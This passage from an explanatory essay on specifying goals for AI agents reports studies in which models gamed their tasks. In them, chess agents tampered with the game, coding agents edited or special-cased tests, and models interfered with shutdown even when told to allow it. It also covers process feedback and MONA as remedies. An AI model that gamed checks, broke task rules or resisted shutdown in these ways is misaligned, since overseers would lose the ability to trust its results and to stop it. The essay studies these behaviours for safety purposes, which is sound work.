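Someone who knows what the order meant has to check the formula against it. Quansah and Bonnah translate formulas back into English for people who don't read logic. Their intermediate language would render the two formulas in the second row as "always, if open, then eventually, closed" and "if always, open, then eventually, closed". A busy technician could easily miss the difference. She would be more likely to notice it if the system also described a run that satisfies the formula, such as one in which the robot closes the door on Monday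 and leaves it open from Tuesday onwards.

### Acting without a formula

A language-model agent usually consists of a model and a program around it. The program gives the model an instruction and a list of available tools, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the text, and asks for the next action. This loop does not have to specify whether "Fix the program so that the tests pass" is about the tests, the program or the act of fixing. The instruction stays in the text, but the program need not contain a success condition that anyone could inspect.

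A language-model agent can also meet all three conditions for pursuing a goal by any means: it can treat the result as what matters, choose any action its tools permit, and try again after a failure. If its tools include a command line, there are far too many possible actions to list, unlike in the laboratory example.

#### Winning at chess

In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told agents to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. An agent could play normally and almost certainly lose, or interfere with the game outside the rules.

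In the first reported results, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Both are reasoning models, which produce many intermediate steps before answering. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models and tried to interfere only after the researchers told them that normal play would not succeed.

The instruction to win specifies a result but not the rules of chess. Most people would consider the rules part of the order, just as a technician who wants a door closed assumes that the freezer will stay on. But the models had no realistic way to win legally, so the experiment resembles the laboratory case in which the obstacle is too heavy to move. It shows what these models did when acceptable means failed, but is much weaker evidence of what they do when an acceptable method works.

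#### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench*, published by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in 2025, has a clearer criterion for breaking an instruction. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. An agent can therefore pass only by departing from the description, for example by changing the tests or writing a special case for them.

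Unlike on ordinary benchmarks, the ideal pass rate here is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software repairs. Stricter instructions about what to do with faulty tests lowered the pass rate, very steeply in some settings, and hiding the tests from the agent brought it close to zero.

These controls support different remedies. Stricter wording adds a constraint that the original order left out, and its effect suggests that the behaviour came partly from uncertainty about which source to follow. Hiding the tests limits what the agent can do, however it interprets the order, but also prevents legitimate uses of the tests, such as finding and fixing a mistake.

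#### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the computer would shut down if they asked for another problem. A model could allow the shutdown and leave the series unfinished, or interfere with it and continue. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7.

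In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed a simpler explanation than self-preservation for o3's interference with shutdown. The model had been told both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, o3 and the smaller o4-mini stopped interfering altogether.

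Planning languages make explicit which instruction takes priority. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's order, but their restore constraint gives way to it. The English sentence "allow yourself to be shut down" could correspond to either. If a model treats it like a restore constraint, finishing the problems comes first.

Schlatter and colleagues answered with further experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, using clearer instructions and more models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models still interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, one of them in up to 97% of runs. The rates depended on how clear the instruction was, whether the prompt suggested that the model's own survival was at stake, and where the instruction appeared. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers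 normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

Removing the ambiguity stopped o3 and o4-mini from interfering with shutdown, so ambiguity explains their original result well. It cannot fully explain why other models kept interfering after the instructions had settled the priority. Wording and position also affected the models' behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one fixed preference about shutdown to any of them.

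### What a run can show about a goal

An observer can describe each of these runs with a formula. The chess agents acted as if they had the goal ◇won, and the programming agents as if they had ◇(tests passed). A run that satisfies ◇won shows that the formula fits as a specification. But a goal in van Riemsdijk and colleagues' sense is one the program itself uses to choose its actions, and the run doesn't establish that the program used ◇won this way.

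A GOAL agent's goals can be read directly from its goal base. A language model has no such list. Its behaviour comes from numerical parameters adjusted in training, which may or may not contain something that works like a stored goal. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, which can be useful evidence, especially if a plan appears in it before the model carries it out, but this text may not be a complete account of what produced the action.

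Training on outcomes may instead explain what the agents did. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, and a program strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. If the score depends on passing tests, and a model sometimes passes by writing a special case for them, training strengthens that habit along with honest problem-solving. The model may later use the same habit on a new task without representing "tests passed" as an aim and working out how to reach it. In the shutdown case, training could similarly strengthen a general tendency to get past obstacles to completing a task.

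Experiments would help to separate these explanations. If a model resists shutdown because it has a goal of continuing to run, it should also resist when no task remains. If it resists out of a habit of finishing tasks, the resistance should end with the task. If it has misunderstood its priorities, a clear instruction should end the resistance. To test whether the model plans towards a result, researchers could block the familiar method and see whether it finds another way to reach the same result. They could also check whether it stops using the familiar method once that method no longer works.

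These explanations can all be true at once. Training on outcomes might produce a real internal goal as well as habits, and a model with such a goal can still misread an instruction. The behaviour matters to someone deciding whether to give the agent access to a laboratory's power supply, even if nobody knows the cause. The cause affects which remedy will work, because clearer wording corrects a misunderstanding but may do little to change a habit.

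### Feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps

Training on outcomes may encourage any means that earn a good score, so a developer could give feedback on the steps instead. This resembles choosing between a declarative goal and a procedure, except that the developer chooses during training and the result is a tendency rather than a rule. A robot trained only on whether the door ends up closed would get full marks for closing it by cutting the power. A supervisor giving feedback on steps could mark that action down.

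Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022 in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback*. Their models solved school-level problems and wrote out their working. Feedback on the final answer alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on each step, and it required less labelling. But to get correct reasoning, the researchers needed either feedback on the steps or a learned scoring model that imitated it.

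Among solutions with correct answers, the study's best method reduced the rate of faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the best earlier result. Checking only the answers would miss these errors. However, faulty reasoning in a school exercise does little harm, and the study did not test agents that could cause damage while working toward an answer.

NeuroNL2LTL's training has a similar gap between what it rewards and what its designers want. After ordinary training on examples, Quansah and Bonnah rewarded formulas that parsed, that some but not all runs could satisfy, and that needed little repair. The reward did not depend on whether the formula matched the requirement, so for the order "Keep the door closed", ◇closed would receive the same reward as □closed. The extra training still helped, since the share of equivalent formulas was 27.8% with it and 18.2% without it. An imperfect reward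 can improve a model, at least while the easiest way to increase the reward is to do the task better.

#### Plans that pay off later

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA (*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*), a method for cases in which a supervisor can judge single steps but might miss a plan spread over several. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end also strengthens the earlier steps that made it possible. If tampering with a sensor at step 1 leads to a high score at step 5, step 1 receives part of the credit.

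MONA cuts this connection by training each step only on its immediate reward and on a supervisor's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. This judgement is "non-myopic" because it considers the future, but the actual later score is not used to train the earlier step. Tampering with the sensor therefore brings an advantage in training only if the supervisor approves of it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent gets a reward for each, and it can collect more by first blocking the camera's view. An agent with ordinary training learned to do this, while one trained with MONA did not. The researchers also tested language models in tasks where the model writes both tests and code, and in simulated reviews of loan applications. MONA again reduced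 exploitation of the reward over several steps.

MONA doesn't prevent harm that fits into a single step. If cutting the power closes the door at once and the immediate reward depends only on the door, MONA can train a robot to cut the power. The method also limits the agent to steps whose value the supervisor can recognize, so the agent may never learn a good strategy whose first move looks pointless.

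A supervisor can also overlook a harm, such as the trolley in front of the fire exit. If she approves of clearing the path because it lets the robot push the door, training strengthens that step, just as training on outcome feedback would have.
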